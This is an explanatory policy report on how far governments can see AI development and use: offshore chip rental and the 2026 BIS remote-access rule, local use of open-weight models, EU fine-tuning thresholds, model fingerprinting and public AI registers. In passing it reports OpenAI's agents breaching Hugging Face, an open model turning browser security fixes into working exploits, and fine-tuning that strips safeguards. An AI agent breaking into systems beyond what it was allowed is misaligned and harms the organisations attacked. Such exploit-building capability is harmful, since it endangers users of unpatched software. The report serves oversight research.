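Moving a company or its computing to another country is a form of jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, train or host so that weaker or less informed authorities have oversight. An AI company can move at least five things separately.

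| What moves | Who loses sight of what | Who may still have a record |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | The old home country loses the filings and accounts, and often the power to demand more | The new country's company registry, and investors |
| Its staff | The old home country loses the people who could explain the work or report a danger | The new country's payroll and visa offices |
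| The data centre | The developer's home country loses inspections and electricity records, and the country that exported the chips may not know what they are doing | The data centre's operator and its electricity supplier |
| The customer account | The seller's government sees a sale to a local firm and may miss the foreign parent | The seller, if it asks who owns its customer |
| The market served | The country left out gets no release documents and few complaints from users | Authorities wherever the company still sells |

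Suppose a developer keeps its registration and engineers in Beijing but trains its model in Malaysia on American chips. China can find the company, Malaysia can find the data centre, and the United States may know who first bought the chips. None of the three governments can identify the training run without records from the developer or the data centre.

### Renting what a company can't buy

American export law treats chips as goods. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the unit receiving them is elsewhere. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer.

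The rental was lawful because BIS had concluded in January 2009, years before anyone trained a large language model, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asia Times. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law. If each server held eight chips, a common number, they had about 2,400 chips. At the rate assumed in earlier examples, those chips could train the 70-billion-weight model in about eleven weeks.

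Larger companies did the same. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models abroad and that offshore training rose steadily after the United States tightened restrictions on sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing examined the growing risks of the practice in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. People in the industry told the magazine that many developers now train abroad and run the finished models at home. China had plenty of low-end and mid-range computing, but too little high-end computing to train very large models. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

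Caijing also lists what was already illegal: renting without permission while under American sanctions, hiding the real customer behind a shell company or false documents, and smuggling the chips home. Hiding the customer is the hardest to tell from lawful renting, because the data centre's operator sees a paying customer with a local address either way.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that the total amount of computing Chinese companies rent is unknown, because cloud providers that track it don't publish it. The paper offers rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves rented offshore computing out of its totals for China, so anyone who used those totals to judge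 what Chinese developers can train would underestimate it.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. By August, BIS was reportedly investigating overseas rentals.

### A bill, a rush and a rule

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate version. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, and even if it became law, BIS would have to write a rule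 to use the new power.

In early November a scandal broke over ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, and Chinese companies reportedly feared that it would speed up the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters account of 12 November, which said that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas capacity, smaller developers were considering it, and some companies had asked data centres about reservations. The account relies on three unnamed people and identifies no signed contract, so it is evidence of interest in renting early but not of how much anyone rented.

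BIS announced its own rule on 16 November, with the stated aim of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which has legal force before the agency has considered public comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the agency may still revise the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A company that reserved capacity in early November may therefore have gained only three months. News reports that the rule was delayed by 90 days seem to have confused this licence deadline with the date the rule took effect.

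The first part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

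989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the rate assumed earlier, 760 chips running for a year would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's compute threshold. They would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model and nearly four years to train the 400-billion-weight one. The engineers in Kuala Lumpur rented about three times the limit, if their chips were as fast as H100s.

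The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A customer could stay below it by splitting its rentals among unconnected operators, though training across separate sites is slower. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how linked sites are added up to be among the main subjects of industry comments.

Under the second part, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of whom the data centre serves. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports could be the most useful part of the rule for an authority that wants to know where chips go, although they will cover the companies Washington is least worried about.

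For everyone else, the rule relies on data-centre operators, which must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A similar BIS rule in January had made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). An operator earns rent from the customers it has to investigate, so it is a weaker informant than a Danish employer. But it can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, so the threat of losing its supply gives it a strong reason to investigate.

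Lawyers may also argue about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about this "contestable". As recently as May, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that its guidance on Chinese-owned firms did not require them to stop using their chips.

The first effects came through Malaysia's own government. On 18 November its trade minister said that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Six days later the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia's investment agency was assigned to tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes an anonymous former project manager who thinks up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen".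 That is one person's guess, but a property consultant in Johor also said that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

### Moving the account or the headquarters

A company that can't rent chips can still buy access to a finished model. OpenAI and Google confirmed in 2026 that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal.

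The sellers knew who these customers were, so the government could have learned of the sales by asking them. It is less clear what the subsidiaries did with the service. A model's answers can help an office in Singapore write software, or they can be used to train a new model in Beijing, a practice called distillation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. A company registry would not reveal distillation, but a developer's usage logs might show it as an unusual volume or pattern of requests.

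Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China. In 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off many of its Chinese employees. The US Treasury had already asked about an American venture fund's investment in Manus, because American rules restrict investment in some Chinese AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus. China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and in April the country's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition.

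Neither government treated the Singapore address as settling the matter. China no longer received the company's routine filings, but it still had a legal claim over technology developed in China. However, few small AI companies attract a $2 billion bid, and China might not have looked so closely at a move that drew less attention. The case also shows a problem with the November rule, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A developer that really moves its headquarters to Singapore may no longer count as Chinese, even if most of its engineers and customers stay the same.

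### What changed for tax havens

Tax authorities have dealt with the same problem for much longer. The French tax office could rarely detect a French resident's undeclared Swiss bank account, because Swiss banks kept their clients' names secret. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they signed treaties to share bank information. They signed more than 300 that year.

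In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2014) measured the treaties' effect on bank deposits by comparing pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced the deposits that a country's residents held in a haven by about 11 per cent. Little of that money seems to have returned home. It moved mainly to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, so the least cooperative havens gained business.

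Under most of these treaties, countries shared information only on request. To make a request, a French official had to name a taxpayer and give grounds for suspicion, which is hard to do when the account is secret. Kwon and Casper found the same circular problem with internal AI models.

Under later agreements, tax authorities no longer had to request account information from other countries. Under a common standard that countries began using in 2017, banks identify foreign account holders and report their balances and income every year to the local tax authority, which passes the reports to the holders' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories have joined. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP, but that only around a quarter of it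 escaped tax, compared with nearly all of it a decade earlier. It estimated that offshore evasion had fallen by about a factor of three.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain because these are estimates of money that people were trying to hide, and other reforms happened in the same years. The standard covers bank accounts and financial assets but not houses, and the Observatory warns that some owners have evaded it by moving money into property.

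Automatic exchange worked partly because banks already knew their customers, and because a bank had less to fear from reporting once its rivals had to report too. A standard form let a computer match a Swiss account to a French tax return. The United States had also shown how to make banks cooperate, with a 2010 law that imposed a 30 per cent tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that would not report their American clients.

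Some of this applies to AI. Data-centre operators know who pays them, even if not always who owns the payer, and the threat of withholding chips resembles the threat of taxing a bank's payments. The worldwide part of the November rule avoids the weakness of the 2009 treaties, since a Chinese developer can't escape it by moving from Malaysia to another country such as Vietnam. The licence requirement for five named countries, on its own, would have encouraged such a move. The American threat will weaken if data centres can buy good chips elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

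The larger difference is that, in the rental case, the government seeking the information is not the companies' own. France asks Switzerland about French taxpayers, whom it can then tax, but the United States is asking Malaysia about Chinese companies. China has no obvious reason to help, and Malaysia earns money from those companies. The tax model fits better when a developer trains abroad to avoid its own government. For example, if a Californian company trained a model in Johor, Malaysia could report the rental to California, and California could act on it.

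Reports would also have to arrive much faster than the yearly ones on bank accounts. A bank balance is usually still there when the report comes in, but a developer with 20,000 chips can train the 400-billion-weight model in 52 days and then copy the weights to another country. An authority that received reports once a year would learn about the model only after it had been trained.

### Following the product instead of the company

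A government can also regulate a model when it enters the country's market, wherever it was made. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also applies to an AI system operated abroad if its output is used in the EU. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its technical documents and answers questions from the authorities. The Act's compute threshold counts all the training, so moving some of it to Malaysia doesn't lower a model's total. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

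This works well on a company that wants European customers, since moving its staff, servers and registration abroad doesn't move those customers. But it works badly on a developer that trains a model in another country and uses it only there, because that developer has placed nothing on the EU market. The European Commission has little reason to know the model exists and could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European sales or property.

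Some companies leave part of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it released image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Anyone in the EU who found a copy could still run it, because the licence didn't prevent them from downloading it. The authorities may then have to worry about users whom no company has agreed to serve.

An AI agent operated from another continent can break into a European hospital's computers even if nobody in Europe has bought it. European prosecutors could investigate the break-in, but only after the damage was done. A law that placed duties on whole companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover some of these cases. The EU could require a developer that sells any model in Europe to declare its unreleased models too. That would cover most of today's large American developers, but it would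 also give companies another reason to stay out of Europe.

### Is it evasion at all?

People who call such a move "evasion" assume that one country's rules are the right ones. In *The Law Market* (2009), the legal scholars Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein defend the freedom of people and companies to choose which law governs them. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware while doing nearly all their business in other states, and courts accept the choice. On this view, governments that can lose companies have a reason to repeal bad rules, and everyone can learn when governments try different rules.

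Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, made a version of this case to parliament on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies produce there, but would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was talking about making chips, but the same principle applies to renting them. The United States may set terms for its own companies, and Malaysia decides who else can do business in Malaysia.

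Chinese developers who rented chips in Johor were mostly obeying the law of every country involved. American export rules can also serve American business. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that local operators in Singapore will need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google get exemptions.

The Delaware comparison is weaker for dangerous models. Shareholders who dislike Delaware law can sell their shares, and most of its consequences fall on people who chose to deal with the company. But a person in Manila whose bank is attacked by a model trained in Johor had no say in Malaysian law. Choice of law is easiest to defend when the people who bear the risk took part in the choice, so it suits labour rules or corporate tax better than models that could help cause a catastrophe.

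Countries can share information without settling this. Members of the bank-reporting system still set their own tax rates, and Malaysia could tell other governments who rents large clusters there without adopting their rules on who may rent them. It could reasonably expect the same in return. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry says American authorities did little to help its own investigation of Supermicro's servers, despite repeated requests.

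## What can be seen once a model runs on the user's own hardware?

The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur needed a data centre, and its operator at least knew that somebody was renting 300 servers. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a home computer, which is called local inference, and regulators then have no operator to ask.

### One request on two machines

Suppose a programmer asks a model to look for security flaws in a piece of software. The request could read the same whether the programmer maintains the software or wants to break into it.

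If the model is hosted, the programmer opens an account with an email address or phone number, and usually pays by card for heavy use. The provider can record each request and answer, along with the time and network address. Providers commonly run a filter, a separate program that scores requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block an answer or flag an account. A reviewer can then read the flagged request alongside the programmer's earlier ones, which may make its purpose clearer. The provider can suspend the account and keep the log for the police.

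To run a model on their own computer, the programmer downloads its files once, usually from a hub, a website where people publish models. After that, the computer can process the request without an internet connection. The model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, but nobody except the programmer learns of the refusal.

| Record | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider can link every request to it | At most, a hub account used for the download |
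| Payment | Card or invoice for the service | Receipt for the computer |
| Log | Requests, answers and times, for as long as the provider keeps them | Whatever the user chooses to keep |
| Filter | The provider learns of blocked and flagged requests | None, unless the user installs one |
| Suspension | The provider can close the account or withdraw the model from everyone | Nobody can do either |

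Some cases fall in between. Many companies host open-weight models for a fee, so they have account and payment records, but some promise not to keep any requests. *How far behind are open models* notes that people who test models may choose such hosts to keep their test questions private. A user can also run a private copy on rented chips. The cloud provider then knows who the customer is and how many chip-hours they used, but doesn't see the requests. How much an authority could learn therefore depends mostly on who runs the model, which the user can choose when the weights are public.

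### How good is a model that fits on one card?

A computer runs a model fastest when all the weights fit in the memory of its graphics card. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but users can round them to about four bits, which is called quantization, usually with a modest loss of quality. Four bits is half a byte, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up

32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes

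and fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier examples needs 35 gigabytes and just misses. The 400-billion-weight one needs 200 gigabytes, or at least seven such cards.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single graphics card costing under $2,500 at the time matched the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, a 32-billion-weight model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74 per cent. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 85 per cent in August 2025. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer.

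That measurement is more than a year old, and a 2026 forecast points to a longer lag, at least for the largest open models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so this would happen around the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when the comparison includes large ones, which people can run on several data-centre chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months.

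In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer exercises. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber.

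These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's general index, the gap would be closer to eight months than four. All the estimates also cover only models that companies have released or announced, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger ones in-house.

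### When is a changed model a new one?

People who download a model often change it, so a register of models would need a rule for when a changed model gets its own entry. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines contain one. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and the suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

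3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

which would occupy 20,000 chips for about two weeks and cost roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Very few fine-tunes come anywhere near this. If the original has 400 billion weights, its developer trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens, and a modifier who adjusts all the weights would have to add more than 4 trillion. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens, the length of about a thousand books, takes

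6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or less than a thousandth of one per cent of the original compute. Eight chips could do the arithmetic in under a day.

Some real fine-tunes are much larger. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested five models that other developers had fine-tuned from the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. Meta had trained the original on 2 trillion tokens, so the biggest fine-tune used about a quarter as much compute. The second biggest, with 13 billion tokens, used well under 1 per cent.

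The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test now and calls it mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It also wanted to exempt most people who adapt models from these duties, which is reasonable for someone training a model to summarise invoices. But the amount of added training is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the test would exempt anyone who did this with little compute.

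If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, and that model is in the EU's most closely regulated class, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP modifying the model in the example would then pass the threshold if the original developer had kept its compute figure secret, but not if the developer had published it.

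Whether further training legally creates a new model also depends on who does it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life. The developer must keep its documents up to date. If an outsider did 10²⁵ FLOP of extra training, however, the result could legally be a new model.

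The test also does not seem to add up the compute used by successive modifiers. If four companies in turn each used 30 per cent of the original compute, they would more than double the total without any of them crossing the threshold. Modification on that scale is expensive enough to be rare, though chains of smaller changes are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, were of models that people had derived from a base model in two or more rounds.

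A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change and the new data. If the original model was in the most closely regulated class, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could set a different threshold.

The original developers may have little to file either. EU law can exempt models under a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, unless they fall in the most closely regulated class, which normally starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that five prominent open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Unless the Commission individually places such models in the regulated class, the exemption could cover some of the most capable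 models that anyone can download.

### Millions of models and their parents

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw their family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies, which are the same model in a smaller file, so anyone counting entries would count Granite many times.

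Counts of descendants vary widely for this reason. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, or over 200,000 counting every model whose owner had tagged it with Qwen's name. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 added daily. The same month Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Growth explains most of the difference between Hugging Face's March and August figures, but Alibaba must have been counting something broader.

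The family trees also rely on self-reporting, because whoever uploads a model states its parent and licence. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 parents with their direct offspring and found that the licence had changed in 15 per cent of cases, often to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the agreement too. When the licence changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits. A third of all models had no description, and a derived model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's.

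Researchers are therefore looking for signs of ancestry in the models themselves. *TokenPrint* (2026) asks each model the same 250 questions and records the tokens that rank highest late in its calculations. To compare two models, it divides the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Fine-tunes of the same base scored 0.39 on average, and models with no known connection scored 0.22. But models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, so a high score can mean shared data instead of shared ancestry.

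*TokenPrint* also tried to identify the base models of five models that DeepSeek had trained partly on its R1 model's answers. The correct base ranked first once and second four times, for an average rank of 1.8. This would give an investigator a good shortlist but not a firm identification.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) did better by comparing internal patterns linked to refusals. It matched all 76 derived models to the right one of six base families, and models with no common ancestor scored close to zero. Even with no errors in 76 models, the true error rate could be as high as about 4 per cent, so a hub that checked 200 new Qwen derivatives a day could get about eight wrong.

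A model's origin is harder to establish when someone has changed the model a lot or wants to disguise it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* trained related and unrelated models further on children's stories and on computer code. Existing methods tended to track similarity of subject matter, but the paper's own method identified the true descendants in both cases. For image generators, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) found that the true base was the closest match at 10 of 12 points during fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether two developers trained their models separately, and shows that an earlier method failed when someone deliberately altered the weights.

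That test needs both sets of weights, and the other methods need at least a way to query the suspect model. These methods could help a hub check what an uploader declares, or help police identify the model on a seized computer. They can't find a model that nobody has uploaded, and a match to Qwen would leave an investigator with an enormous number of possible users.

### Where an authority could still look

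Most downloaded models pass through a hub. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identified Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Hugging Face holds every public upload to its site, along with each model's declared parent and number of downloads, and it is independent of most of the developers it would report on. By its own figures, the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads, so a small team could keep track of the models behind about half of all downloads.

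A model's popularity doesn't show how dangerous it is. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, and a fine-tune made for crime could easily be among them, or on no hub at all. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since one person can share a file with thousands of others and automated systems download the same small models repeatedly.

A hub could ask people to identify themselves before downloading the few most capable models, and it could automatically test which model a new upload was derived from. Testing uploads seems better, because it doesn't reduce users' privacy and it lets an authority check what the uploader says about the model's origin. Identity checks would deter casual misuse, but they would push some people to get copies elsewhere. EU law requires neither measure of the hub, because it treats the developer who uploads a model as the provider.

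Records of hardware sales and rentals are more useful for the biggest open models. Running one quickly takes several data-centre chips, and the cloud provider or dealer that supplies them will have a record. A register of gaming-card buyers would be almost useless, because it would list mainly people who play games and wouldn't show which of them had ever downloaded a model. As smaller models improve, more of the abilities that worry governments will be available on gaming cards.

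Businesses that sell products built on open-weight models are probably the easiest part of local use to regulate. They have names, customers and invoices, and the EU's rules for AI systems apply to them whoever made the model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. This approach works with firms that respond, but not with anonymous uploaders or criminals who have no customers. A company's staff may also run models that the company never declared.

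Finally, the harm done with a model can be seen, but only after it happens. A hospital whose computers stop working in an attack will call the police, who can trace payments and network traffic and examine seized machines as they would in any other case. They may never learn which model the attacker used, but often they won't need to know.

### The case for and against open weights

Private local use protects people with good reasons for keeping a request to themselves. A doctor can summarise a patient's notes, or a lawyer a client's papers, without sending either to a technology company. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, control and the ability to audit a model among the reasons for its spread. (Privacy from the state is a separate argument, which applies to hosted models too.)

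Open weights make a model's users harder for an authority to observe, but they make the model itself easier to examine. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, could download GLM-5.2 and judge its cyber skills to be well below those of the strongest closed American models. By contrast, METR needed Anthropic's consent to study Claude in depth. The research on ancestry described above depends largely on public weights.

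The opposing argument is that a provider has a chance to notice misuse. A provider that learns what to look for can search its old logs, as Anthropic did after the break-ins, although providers do miss things and a suspended customer can open another account. Nobody can run such a search over the private computers where people use GLM-5.3. Epoch AI reported in October that this model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

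Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, since a software company with skilled staff may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, while a small hospital probably won't.

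A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a strong argument for testing the most capable open-weight models before release, when the developer can still withhold them, and for leaving ordinary fine-tunes alone. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far.

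Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American or British agency can't make them delay a release for testing. But it can test today's closed models, and if open models trail them by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, those tests give some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's concern that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Within those months, software makers would have to find and fix the flaws a new closed model can exploit and get the updates to users.

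## Do registers and identifiers show where AI is in use?

Governments can ask organisations to declare their AI on a register, an official list with set fields for each entry. They can do this even when a model runs on an organisation's own machines and leaves no log with a provider, because the company or public office using it still has a name and an address. A register of AI use may have to cover thousands of organisations, many of which know little about the software they bought, while New York's register of frontier developers has to cover only a handful of companies.

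### What goes on the form

Suppose a city council buys software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and forty of its offices use it. If the register requires one entry per product, the council files one entry, and a reader can't tell that forty offices use the software. If it requires one entry per office using the product, the council files forty, and someone counting entries may think the council has forty systems.

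The council also has to decide whether the software counts as AI. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) point out in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that guidelines on the EU's AI Act give linear and logistic regression, which are simple statistical methods, as examples of methods that are not AI. If the fraud score came from one of these, the council might not have to declare it, though a wrong score would do a claimant just as much harm.

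The law may require the software's maker, the council or both to file. The maker knows how it tested the product, and the council knows what its staff do with the scores. A register with entries only from makers can therefore show that a product exists but not where it is used. In most public registers, the organisation that uses the system fills in the entry and nobody independent checks it. If there is also no penalty for not filing, a missing entry is as hard to interpret as a missing report under voluntary incident disclosure.

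Most governments do not require agencies to register their AI uses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists to which agencies could contribute voluntarily.

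### What 8,368 entries contain

Das and Guha collected 8,368 entries from national registers and international catalogues covering 72 countries, and sorted the information into 23 common fields. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal against a decision. Two registers covered risks (the Dutch and American), two covered the legal basis (the French and Dutch), and two covered any outside evaluation (the French and American).

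Longer forms had more blanks. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies had filled them in 54.9 per cent of the time on average. Argentina's had five, all complete. A ranking by completion would put Argentina far ahead, but an average American entry has about

21 × 0.549 ≈ 11.5

fields filled in, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. Either way, the figures record only whether a field had something in it, not whether it was true.

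Counting entries would also overstate how much AI governments are using. Of the entries that gave a stage, 49.5 per cent were for systems in operation, and most of the rest were for systems in development or on trial. NASA supplied 14.6 per cent of the American entries, more than any other agency, which could mean that it uses a lot of AI or that it reports its use carefully.

A better test of what registers miss comes from countries that also appear in a separate European catalogue, Public Sector Tech Watch.

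| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in European catalogue | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |

The overlap between two lists can give an estimate of the total, as in the earlier example of smuggled chips. For Norway, the estimate is

179 × 65 ÷ 48 ≈ 240

systems, so the national register would have about three-quarters of them. The same sum gives about 28,000 for the Netherlands, which nobody should take seriously. The method assumes that the lists are independent and that researchers recognise every match. Das and Guha checked possible matches by hand and say they may have missed systems that the two lists described differently. The lists also favour different things, since 91 per cent of the Dutch register's entries were systems in operation while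 41 per cent of the European catalogue's were pilots. The low overlap is good evidence that neither list is a census, but it can't show how many systems are missing from both.

### Blank fields in Germany

Germany has no national register of government AI. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for one into checklists and compared them with what any visitor could see on the two main existing platforms. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") covers the federal administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems, and by May 2026 it had 115 active ones and 205 at various stages of planning or retirement. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, is mainly a showcase for research and industry. It listed 1,305 projects and published nothing about their risks.

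The Marktplatz has fields for a data protection impact assessment, a study of how a system's use of personal data could harm people. These fields were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and no entry explained why. An official may have skipped the field, the agency may never have done the assessment, or the law may not have required one. A form could require officials to state which explanation applies, and a survey of 34 European registers that the study cites recommends something similar.

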